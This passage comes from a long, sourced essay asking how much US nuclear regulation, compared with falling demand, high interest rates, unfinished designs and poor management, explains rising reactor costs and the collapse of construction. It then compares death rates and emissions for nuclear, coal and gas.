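The NRC temporarily stopped issuing licences, then introduced hundreds of new requirements, including rules on fire protection, backup cooling and emergency planning. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, regulators learned that they had concentrated on equipment failure and paid too little attention to confusing controls, poor training and bad communication. These were real faults, and ignoring them would have been negligent.

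The new requirements also applied to plants still under construction. Lovering and colleagues found that the median reactor finished after the accident cost 2.8 times as much as the median reactor finished before it and took 2.2 times as long to build. Some of the later reactors cost close to $11,000 per kilowatt. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* argues that the power to order changes to half-built plants raised costs more than any other regulatory power in this period.

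Cohen says that the lessons of Three Mile Island added only a few per cent to the cost of a plant. This is far below the factor of 2.8 because Cohen counts only the improvements themselves, while the factor of 2.8 compares two groups of reactors. Those finished later had mostly started later, so more of the rules from the mid-1970s applied to them. Plants that were in trouble for other reasons were also more likely to be unfinished in 1979, which puts them in the expensive group regardless of what the NRC did after the accident. Touran's figures for retrofits also suggest that the accident had a limited effect. Only 12 per cent of the retrofit cost was related to it, while 50 per cent came from other regulation and 38 per cent from improvements that utilities chose to make.

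St. Lucie 2 in Florida shows that the new rules didn't have to be ruinous. Builders were still working on the reactor when the accident happened, yet they completed it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. That was more than almost any plant of the early 1970s had cost, but less than a third of the cost in the worst cases.

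In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that overnight costs leave out interest, and they accuse Lovering and colleagues of selecting their data. On the American figures, the objection about interest helps the critics of regulation, because delays add interest and the reactors under construction in 1979 had the longest delays.

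The cost series can't show how much of the increase was due to rules, because design, management, labour and demand for electricity were changing in the same years. Still, it makes it hard to deny that regulation was a major cause. Whether this was over-regulation depends on what harm the rules prevented, and therefore on how dangerous radiation is.

### How dangerous is a low dose?

Large doses of radiation cause cancer, and among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki the risk rose roughly in line with the dose. The dispute is about doses below about 100 millisieverts, where any extra cancers are hard to find among all the others. The Breakthrough Institute puts the average dose to the two million people living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island at about 0.02 millisieverts. LNT would predict two deaths from that dose, but around 400,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study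 could confirm or refute the prediction.

Devanney spends more than a quarter of his book arguing against LNT. He argues that cells repair broken DNA all the time but make many more mistakes when a large dose overwhelms them, so a dose should do much less harm if it is spread over years. His most striking example is Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium in a secret experiment after wrongly diagnosing him with terminal cancer. Stevens received 64 sieverts over more than 20 years, although a tenth of that dose would have killed him all at once. He died of heart failure at 79.

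The example is limited evidence against LNT. A sudden dose of six sieverts kills through radiation sickness, which everyone agrees has a threshold, while LNT is a theory about cancer. One man who didn't die of cancer is also weak evidence about a risk that most exposed people escape. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, already makes some allowance for slow exposure by halving its estimate of the risk per sievert at low doses and dose rates. Crawford, who found the book compelling, warns that its reading of the studies is "not always the conclusion written in the papers".

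The best direct evidence comes from people who received small doses over many years. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) follows about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States who wore radiation badges. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported that the workers' rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 27 to 77 per cent. Hardly any worker received a full gray, which for this kind of radiation is equivalent to a sievert. At 20 millisieverts, near the average dose, the increase is about 1 per cent.

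When the researchers looked only at workers who had received less than 100 millisieverts, the estimated risk per unit of dose roughly doubled, although the margin of error also widened. If low doses were harmless, the estimate should have fallen towards zero. There was also little sign that spreading a dose over a career makes it safer, since earlier INWORKS results were similar to those for the bomb survivors, who received their doses in an instant. The study's weaknesses include a lack of direct data on smoking, though leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly. It also can't distinguish the risk from zero below 20 millisieverts.

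Critics of LNT can point to places with high natural radiation. A study of about 70,000 people on the coast of Kerala in India, where the sand contains thorium, found no increase in cancer with dose. Its best estimate of the effect was slightly below zero, but its margin of error reached up to an increase of 46 per cent per gray. That is well inside the range from INWORKS, so the two studies are compatible. Together they make a threshold near 100 millisieverts unlikely, but they do not establish what happens at the one or two millisieverts that matter most for people living near a power station.

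Guerra and Khlaaf defend both LNT and ALARA. They point out that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation and the main international advisory bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept LNT, because the alternatives lack solid human data at low doses. They accuse critics of picking the studies that suit them. The repeated reviews are a good defence of LNT as a working assumption but less good as proof that it is true, since a committee can reasonably keep a cautious default while remaining unsure about it. Guerra and Khlaaf also say that no alternative has materialised, but Devanney has proposed an S-shaped curve on which every dose carries some risk but low doses carry far less than LNT implies. He lacks data precise enough to show that his curve fits better.

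Guerra and Khlaaf's main point about ALARA is that "reasonably" is a real restriction. The principle requires regulators to weigh costs, available technology and social factors, and to accept that some reductions in dose aren't worth the money. Guerra and Khlaaf say critics mistake this judgement for a fixed level of exposure that regulators keep pushing down. The NRC's $1,000 rule supports their description of the principle, which is correct, but someone could accept it and still agree with Devanney's complaint about how people have applied ALARA. On practice, they acknowledge concerns that operators may simply minimise doses, or adopt overcautious designs to win approval, and say that these should be dealt with "practically where needed".

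The NRC rejected petitions to abandon LNT in 2021. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consult the departments of energy and defence about exposure limits. Guerra and Khlaaf object that those departments want reactors quickly, partly to power AI data centres, and shouldn't influence a safety limit. Devanney has an interest too, because his company, ThorCon, plans to build reactors in Indonesia.

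A different model of the harm from low doses of radiation wouldn't by itself make reactors much cheaper. Containment buildings, emergency cooling and separated cables are meant to prevent or contain a meltdown, which could expose people nearby to doses that nobody considers safe. But much of the predicted death toll from a large release comes from tiny doses to millions of people far away. If those doses were harmless, the worst accidents would look considerably less deadly, and the most expensive precautions against them would be harder to justify.

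## What else explains the decline of nuclear construction

Higher costs made reactors a bad investment, but utilities also stopped ordering them because they had overestimated how much electricity people would use. From 1971 to 1974 American utilities ordered about 130 reactors. In the next four years they ordered 13, and then none for about three decades. By the end of 2003 they had ordered 259 in all and cancelled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

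Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 per cent of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident at Three Mile Island. That would be about 50 reactors. The accident can't have caused these cancellations, but the rules that regulators had been adding since about 1970 could have.

### Too many power stations

Electricity use in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 per cent a year. A reactor took around ten years to plan and build. Over ten years, demand almost doubles at 7 per cent annual growth but rises by only 34 per cent at 3 per cent, so a utility that had planned for the higher rate would not need about two thirds of its expansion.

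Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than their customers need at the busiest hour. Koomey shows that this reserve rose to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. A spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association, said the utilities' growth forecasts "had to be tossed in the wastebasket". His explanation is more credible because he could easily have blamed regulators instead.

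Slower growth meant that utilities needed fewer plants of every kind, but it doesn't explain why they chose coal for so many of the plants they did build. American coal plants nearly doubled their output between 1973 and 1990. If reactors had stayed as cheap as they seemed in 1970, utilities would probably have built more of them and burned less coal.

Weak demand also made reactors more expensive. A utility that doesn't need a plant yet has a good reason to slow down construction, but it then pays interest for longer and has to comply with any rules that regulators introduce in the meantime. Koomey considers these slowdowns one of the most important reasons for long construction times, as did NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky, writing in January 1980. Nobody has measured how much of the delay was deliberate, but Cohen was wrong to blame all of it on regulators.

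### Interest, markets and gas

American interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent in 1980 and 1981, when the Federal Reserve was trying to stop inflation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) report in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, a plant that cost $1 billion before interest would have cost about $1.5 billion in total if begun in the mid-1960s and $2.9 billion if begun in the mid-1970s.

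These figures exaggerate the real burden, because inflation meant that utilities repaid their loans in dollars that were worth less. Regulators were also partly to blame for the interest costs, because they lengthened construction. But they didn't set interest rates, and a rate of 15 per cent instead of 5 could make a manageable delay ruinous.

Utilities traditionally had local monopolies, and state officials let them charge customers for the plants they built. A 1978 federal law introduced competition by requiring utilities to buy power from certain independent producers. Companies other than utilities generated 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, argues that the law ended nuclear construction in America because investors had to pay for cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers. Orders had already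 collapsed by 1978, so the law can't have started the decline, but it helps explain why orders didn't recover when interest rates fell.

Competitive markets also give investors little reward for building plants that last. To an investor who wants a 10 per cent return, a dollar received in 40 years is worth about two cents today. If a plant earns the same amount every year, extending its life from 30 years to 60 doubles the electricity it produces but adds only about 6 per cent to the present value of its sales. A gas plant that is cheap to build but wears out sooner can easily look like the better investment.

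Cheap gas came too late to explain the collapse of the 1970s, when gas was so scarce that Congress restricted its use in new power stations. Cheap gas mainly explains later closures. About a dozen American reactors have shut in recent years as the industry struggled to compete with gas, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. One was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 although its licence ran until 2034, according to Physics Today. Its owner had finished paying for construction decades earlier, so rules about building reactors can't have closed it, though safety rules still added to its running costs.

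### Reactors without finished designs

Some early reactors cost more to build than their buyers paid. Between 1964 and 1967, manufacturers trying to create a market sold reactors of 600 to 800 megawatts under "turnkey" contracts, for a complete plant at a fixed price. They lost heavily on these contracts. The Dresden plants, Cohen's example of cheap early reactors, were sold this way. Their price left out any loss the manufacturer made, so part of the later increase that Cohen blames on regulation was a return to the real cost. Koomey and colleagues argue that such plants are poor evidence of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost after 1970.

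Utilities then ordered much larger reactors before they had much experience of running the smaller ones. They expected a bigger plant to cost less per kilowatt, as bigger coal plants had. They also began building many plants with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, according to Koomey. This made the projects very vulnerable to new rules, so much of the cost attributed to unstable rules came from the combination of unstable rules and unfinished designs. Starting so early would have caused expensive changes even if the rules had stayed the same. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers used reversed drawings when designing part of the earthquake protection, and the owner discovered the mistake only in 1981.

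American experience casts doubt on whether standard designs would have helped. Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the overnight costs of 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Costs also rose for each of the four standard reactor designs that companies had built most often, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

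This doesn't prove that standardisation fails, because in America only the reactor was standard. Different engineering firms designed the buildings, pipes and cables around it, and later copies were also built under stricter rules and at higher wages than the first. Repeating a reactor design won't make construction cheaper if everything around the reactor keeps changing.

### What the cost accounts show

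Eash-Gates and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate the causes of the increase. For 1976 to 1987 they used a government database that divides the cost of a typical plant with a Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts, such as the turbine, the containment building and supervision on site. They calculated how much each account contributed:

share of account i = (increase in account i) / (increase in the cost of the whole plant)

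Indirect costs, which cover support services, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase, while the reactor design itself stayed the same. The biggest contributions came from head-office engineering, on-site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll taxes and insurance.

Critics of regulation can reasonably attribute much of this to new rules, which create work for engineers and supervisors. In 1988 the database's compilers listed the spread of safety rules, codes and standards first among their explanations for the increase. They also mentioned constant redesign, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. But they also blamed companies for not giving engineers enough time to finish their work before construction started. They gave no amounts for these causes, and nobody knows how much of the 72 per cent was due to regulation.

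To learn more about causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined one part of the plant in detail. The containment building is an airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, and its construction cost can be estimated from drawings. For each material, the calculation is roughly

direct cost = volume × (price per unit of volume + hourly wage / volume installed per hour)

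Between 1976 and 1987, the amount that workers installed per hour fell by 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete, even though the building's design stayed the same. The fall for concrete roughly doubled the labour cost of each cubic metre. Productivity fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally, most sharply between 1979 and 1980.

The date of that drop suggests that the rules introduced after Three Mile Island were partly responsible, but interviews with workers also point to everyday problems on site. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools and materials, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews. Missing tools are usually the fault of managers, although inspections may leave managers less time to deal with them.

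The containment building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 80 per cent of the increase came after 1987. By 2017 Westinghouse had designed the AP1000, a reactor that can cool itself in an emergency without pumps or quick action by operators. Air has to flow between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so each layer must stand on its own, and the steel is five times as thick as in the earlier design. Westinghouse chose this design to make the plant safer and simpler. It allowed cheaper steel and faster installation, but the extra thickness added more to the cost than these changes saved.

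Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and another 30 per cent to research and development, which includes the new shell. They attribute the remaining share, about 40 per cent, to "worsening despite doing", their term for a decline in performance for reasons such as missing tools and poor morale.

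The 30 per cent is best read as a rough minimum for the influence of safety requirements on the cost of one building, the containment. It doesn't apply to nuclear costs as a whole, since the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. It is a minimum because it leaves out indirect effects of the rules, such as the low morale of workers who have to rebuild the same wall, and because some work that companies did to meet the NRC's quality standards counts as research and development. It is rough because records of hours worked don't show why people worked slowly, so dividing the rise between causes takes judgement. The figure is enough to show that regulation mattered, but not that it was the main cause.

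### France and South Korea

If American regulation is the main explanation, costs should have risen much less in countries where rules were stable and opponents had fewer chances to delay a plant. France is the obvious test. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered nearly all the country's reactors, built long series of the same design, and ended up with 58. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) calls this arguably the most successful nuclear programme in any industrialised country, and credits central decisions, standard designs and stable regulation.

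French costs rose anyway. Grubler estimated that, after inflation, the reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those of 1974. It is hard to blame that increase on changing rules or hostile courts. However, Grubler had to reconstruct the costs from public records. In 2012, France's national audit office published cost figures for the reactors themselves. Using these figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque concluded in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015) that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Later reactors did cost more than earlier ones, but within a series of the same size and type, costs fell as builders learned.

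Grubler disputes the new figures. He, Koomey and colleagues point out that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, from a total of €83 billion, and reduced EDF's interest bill from €23 billion to €13 billion. The auditors also gave costs only for pairs of reactors, which hides differences within each pair. Grubler was defending his own estimate, but the omissions are real. They affect the level of costs more than the trend, unless the omitted costs were mainly for the later reactors. It's therefore safe to say that French costs rose, and quite likely that they rose by a factor of less than 3.5.

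Pielke reports that France's 900-megawatt reactors typically took 65 to 90 months to build, while American plants at the time routinely took 150 to 200. The French reactors used a Westinghouse design, so the technology alone doesn't explain the American delays. France's regulators also use LNT and ALARA, so Devanney's explanation doesn't account for the difference well either.

France had both stable rules and a single experienced builder, and it's hard to say which mattered more. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2015) compared French and American plants and found that experience reduced costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. Standard designs also lowered costs indirectly by shortening construction. Dozens of American utilities hired many different firms, so they would have gained less from experience even under French regulation.

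South Korea is a more hopeful case for supporters of nuclear power. According to Lovering and colleagues, its overnight costs fell steadily from the 1970s to the 2000s, by roughly half. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, supporters of their study call it an extraordinary claim that people get worse at building reactors the more they build. The South Korean figures are evidence against that claim as a general rule. They also suggest that reactors can become cheaper under regulation, and that the details of American regulation are more likely to be the problem than the existence of a regulator.

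Koomey and colleagues reply that the South Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and that no outsider has audited them. They add that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries in the study where overnight costs fell in the modern era. Their caution is justified, because in 2012 and 2013 South Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Some of the savings may therefore have come from poor quality control.

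A project in the United Arab Emirates provides some independent evidence. South Korean companies led the construction of four reactors there. The project finished years late, but each kilowatt of capacity cost less than half as much as at the newest American plant. The NRC has approved a version of the same design. If the builders can meet similar safety standards for much less money, most of the difference in cost must come from experience, labour and organisation, or from the way American regulators enforce their standards.

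### Vogtle and Flamanville

The newest American reactors, two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia, were supposed to avoid the problems of the 1970s. The NRC approved the design beforehand and in 2012 issued one licence for both construction and operation, so the owners did not have to wait for a second licensing decision. They expected to spend about $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost around $35 billion. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned construction of two identical reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

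Construction at Vogtle and V.C. Summer began before engineers had finished the detailed design. A factory delivered faulty or late modules, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at the two sites installed steel three to four times more slowly than estimated in the industry's cost guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Nobody had completed an American reactor from scratch in decades, and the companies had to train workers and find suppliers as they went.

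Regulation still made a difference. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, so Westinghouse had to redesign the building around its reactor. Quality rules also made each faulty module expensive to correct. Critics of regulation can fairly add that the industry had lost its skills because earlier rules had stopped it from building, but cheap coal, slow growth in demand and cheap gas had also kept companies from building.

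By 2018 the NRC had licensed ten more reactors at six other sites, and the companies have built none of them. Several of the licences had taken years to obtain, but gas was cheap and the companies could see what was happening at Vogtle. This is strong evidence that permission wasn't the only obstacle, but weaker evidence about the cost of the rules, because a licence doesn't make an expensive design affordable.

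France had a similar failure at Flamanville 3, despite having an experienced utility in EDF. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) reports that EDF expected to build the reactor in 54 months for €3.2 billion, but that after 17 years it had cost more than €23 billion and still wasn't running at full power. The two amounts aren't fully comparable because the larger one includes interest and inflation, but EDF's own estimate without interest still more than tripled.

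ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy, blames "poor choices and worse management". One lesson it draws is that engineers should design reactors to be easy to build, without novelties or unnecessary safety features. This gives critics of regulation some support, since the new design had extra safety systems that French and German regulators wanted. But regulators didn't cause the worst mistakes. EDF itself proposed an unusually high quality standard for certain steam pipes, then didn't make the requirement clear to the contractor. When some of the welds fell short, the French regulator enforced the standard by making EDF repair them, which took years.

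### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the United States has been directly testing the case against regulation. That year's ADVANCE Act lowered licensing fees for advanced reactors and told the NRC to work faster. President Trump's order of 23 May 2025 went much further, giving the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and requiring it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The agency also had to reconsider LNT and ALARA and take economic and national security benefits into account alongside safety. The aim is to increase nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

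The NRC has changed a good deal since then. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a set of licensing rules that suits many kinds of reactor, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. In October it decided to let companies applying for commercial licences use data from reactors tested under the departments of energy and defence. In November it published new rules for public hearings. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the most complex cases should now finish within 18 months and the simplest within six, whereas earlier hearings often took years. Hearings will also start while the NRC's staff are still reviewing an application.

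If regulation is the main obstacle, companies should respond by ordering many reactors with their own money, finishing them in about five years and building each copy for less than the last. If the main obstacles are finance, unfinished designs and bad management, licences will arrive on time but many projects will stall or go far over budget, as Vogtle did.

So far, the NRC is issuing licences faster. In the year after the order, it gave TerraPower a permit to build its reactor at Kemmerer in Wyoming, the first such permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. It also approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and extended the licence of the Robinson plant in under a year. According to POWER, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, declined to predict whether the country would reach 400 gigawatts and said only that the rules would be ready when companies wanted to apply.

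The Department of Energy has moved even faster, because it can authorise test reactors without the NRC. The president had asked for three to achieve criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline, the last just after midnight that day, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). Aalo, which built the last reactor, had broken ground only eight months earlier.

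That was quick, but Department of Energy (2026) describes Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning the reactor produced almost no heat. Most of the difficulty and expense in a power station comes from removing heat safely, turning it into electricity and doing so for decades. Aalo's design is for 10 megawatts, less than a hundredth of one reactor at Vogtle, and the company still needs the NRC's approval to sell it. The tests show that a small reactor can be built quickly when officials cooperate, but not what its electricity will cost.

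A boom in reactor construction wouldn't show which explanation is right, because regulation isn't the only thing that has changed. Data centres have made demand for electricity grow again, and the government is paying for some of the new reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the Army alone awarded up to $2.2 billion in August 2026 for small reactors at its bases. But if companies still build few reactors despite growing demand, public money and a faster regulator, the case against regulation will look much weaker.

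Critics fear that the speed will reduce safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists and officials from Oregon and New York objected to the rule on test data. Opponents argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight, since military data may be secret and the military may accept different risks in its reactors. In response, the NRC added a clause confirming that applicants must meet the same standards as before, and it says it will still review each design independently (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

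That promise depends on having enough experienced staff. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior people and replacing them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Losing reviewers could make reviews both slower and worse. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent panel of safety experts, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

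Any loss of safety would take much longer to notice than a fall in costs. Suppose that 100 new reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one meltdown among them is about 10 per cent. If weaker oversight made meltdowns five times as likely, the chance would rise to about 39 per cent, so the most likely outcome would still be ten years without a meltdown. People could easily mistake that luck for evidence that the old rules had been pointless.

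### How much of the decline regulation explains

Reactor orders would almost certainly have collapsed in the mid-1970s even under the rules of 1970, because utilities had planned for too much growth. But American costs probably wouldn't have risen as far without the regulation that followed. Without that increase in costs, utilities would likely have finished more of the reactors they cancelled and ordered at least a few in the 1980s.

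Regulation alone was also not enough to stop construction. Some American companies built plants at a moderate cost under the same NRC, including St. Lucie 2 and the cheapest plants in Cohen's records. If demand had kept growing at 7 per cent a year and interest rates had stayed low, utilities would probably have kept ordering reactors, though fewer than in 1973.

Regulation is the most plausible candidate for the largest single cause of rising American construction costs in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused more than half of the increase. Slower demand was the main reason orders collapsed, and cheap gas was the main reason working reactors closed after 2012. Unfinished designs, poor management and lost skills caused most of the delays and cost overruns at Vogtle and Flamanville. Andreessen's statement that America "effectively outlawed" nuclear power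 is therefore wrong as a general explanation. He could defend the narrower claim that repeated rule changes during construction made American reactors much more expensive and helped keep utilities from returning to them.

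## What the missing reactors cost in lives and emissions

Reactors save lives mainly by replacing coal. Coal plants release sulphur dioxide and fine particles, which increase the risk of dying from heart and lung disease. The loss from a missing reactor depends on which fuel was burned in its place, and it's the same whether regulators, high interest rates or bad managers stopped the project. Estimates of the loss therefore cover the whole decline in nuclear construction, and regulation caused only part of that decline.

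### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Coal produces far more electricity than nuclear power, so comparing total deaths would be unfair. Researchers compare deaths per terawatt-hour instead. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The most widely quoted rates come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

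| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The rates include deaths from air pollution and accidents, but not from climate change. The differences between wind, nuclear and solar are too small to mean much. The coal and gas figures come from a 2007 study of European power stations by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, which Our World in Data still uses in *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026). European plants have good pollution controls, and later research has found air pollution more harmful than scientists thought in 2007. Our World in Data calculates that the world average for coal could be between 93 and 224.

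The nuclear rate comes from a simple division:

(433 deaths from Chernobyl + 2,314 from Fukushima) / 96,876 terawatt-hours ≈ 0.03

This leaves out deaths in uranium mines and from accidents at work. Markandya and Wilkinson's own nuclear rate, which includes workplace accidents and estimated cancers, is 0.074.

The Chernobyl toll is the more disputed of the two. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, the explosion in April 1986 killed two workers, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within weeks. Another 19 who had survived radiation sickness had died by 2006, mostly from unrelated causes. Contaminated milk and food also gave about 4,800 children and teenagers thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually treat. The cancer had killed 15 of them by 2005 and may eventually kill up to 384, which would bring the total to as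 many as 433.

That total leaves out any cancers among the millions of people who received small doses. In 2005 the World Health Organization put the eventual toll at 4,000, and other estimates ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. These all rely on LNT, the assumption that every dose carries some risk. Greenpeace's estimate was 93,000, according to Live Science's *Chernobyl vs. Fukushima*. Our World in Data prefers the low count, partly because cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher near the plant. But thousands of extra cancers, spread over decades and much of Europe, would be very hard to detect among the millions that occur anyway.

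The choice of Chernobyl death toll makes little difference to the comparison with coal. With 60,000 deaths, the nuclear rate rises to 0.64. With Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000, it is just under 1, about a third of the rate for gas and a twenty-fifth of the rate for coal.

At Fukushima, radiation has killed one person so far, a worker who died of lung cancer. Another 2,313 deaths are attributed to the stress and disruption of the evacuation, though the earthquake and tsunami may have caused some of them. More than 160,000 people left their homes, and hospitals and care homes had to move frail patients. Nobody knows how many people would have died without an evacuation, but the radiation doses were so low that a smaller evacuation might well have saved lives.

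### One reactor for one year

A reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt that produces 90 per cent of its maximum output generates

1 gigawatt × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.9 terawatt-hours a year

At European death rates, a coal plant that produced this much electricity would kill about 194 people a year, and a gas plant about 22. The reactor would kill about one person every four years.

A coal plant with modern filters kills far fewer people. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants killed more than 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020. By then, companies had closed many of the dirtiest plants and fitted others with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Dividing by the electricity the plants produced gives about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour for 1999 to 2007 and about 2 for 2020. At the 2020 rate,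 the coal plant in the example would kill about 16 people a year instead of 194.

Most of the lives that reactors could have saved in America were therefore lost before about 2010. Governments could also have saved many of them by making coal companies install scrubbers sooner. Weak regulation of coal is part of why the absence of reactors was so deadly, although people usually cite the missing reactors as an example of overregulation.

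Scrubbers don't remove carbon dioxide, so the climate benefit of a reactor has shrunk less than the health benefit. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) puts emissions over the whole fuel cycle at 1,045 tonnes per gigawatt-hour for coal, 602 for gas and 65 for nuclear. The reactor in the example would avoid 7.7 million tonnes a year if it replaced coal and 4.2 million if it replaced gas.

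### When working reactors closed

The best evidence comes from Germany and Japan, where reactors really did stop and economists could observe what happened next.

Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and planned to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, used hourly records from power plants to train a model that predicts each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then ran the model as if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after allowing for extra investment in renewables. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that this was still true in 2019.

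The published estimate of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The better-known figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), comes from an earlier draft that put the total cost at about $12 billion. Since the published range is lower, 1,100 may be too high. The draft put the benefits of the closures, such as fewer accidents and less waste, at no more than $2 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

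In Japan, the deaths were linked instead to higher electricity prices. Utilities shut down all the country's reactors after the accident and burned imported fuel, which raised prices by more than a third in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rate of extra deaths was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600, twice the official toll of the evacuation.

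The government was also urging people to save electricity in those years, and if it pressed harder where prices rose most, some of the deaths may not be due to prices. But the estimate doesn't depend on any theory about air pollution, which makes it a useful supplement to the German estimate.

Both studies measure the harm from closing reactors that people had already paid for. The benefits of a new reactor also have to outweigh its construction cost, so the German and Japanese results are a stronger argument against closing old plants than for building new ones. The plants were shut because politicians and a frightened public wanted them shut, not because regulators had made them too expensive.

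### Reactors that already exist, and reactors that nobody built

Kharecha and Hansen started from the electricity that the world's reactors really produced between 1971 and 2009, but they had to assume what would have replaced it. They matched reactors that ran more than 65 per cent of the time with coal plants, which also tend to run steadily, and the rest with gas. This gave a mix of 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas, and the number of deaths prevented is then

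nuclear output × (0.95 × coal rate + 0.05 × gas rate − nuclear rate)

Based on European death rates, nuclear power prevented an estimated 1.84 million deaths and emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it caused about 4,900 deaths. The death rates for coal and gas could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction. If gas had replaced all the nuclear output, the estimate of deaths prevented would fall to about 180,000.

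Coal is the more plausible replacement for most of that period. Kharecha and Hansen point out that efficient gas plants suitable for steady running only became available in the early 1990s, after utilities had built most of the reactors. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal utility, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah reactors over safety problems. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced the lost output almost unit for unit, and that babies born near the plants that burned the extra coal weighed less. Gas is a more likely replacement for reactors that would have opened after 2000, and today the replacement might be wind or solar.

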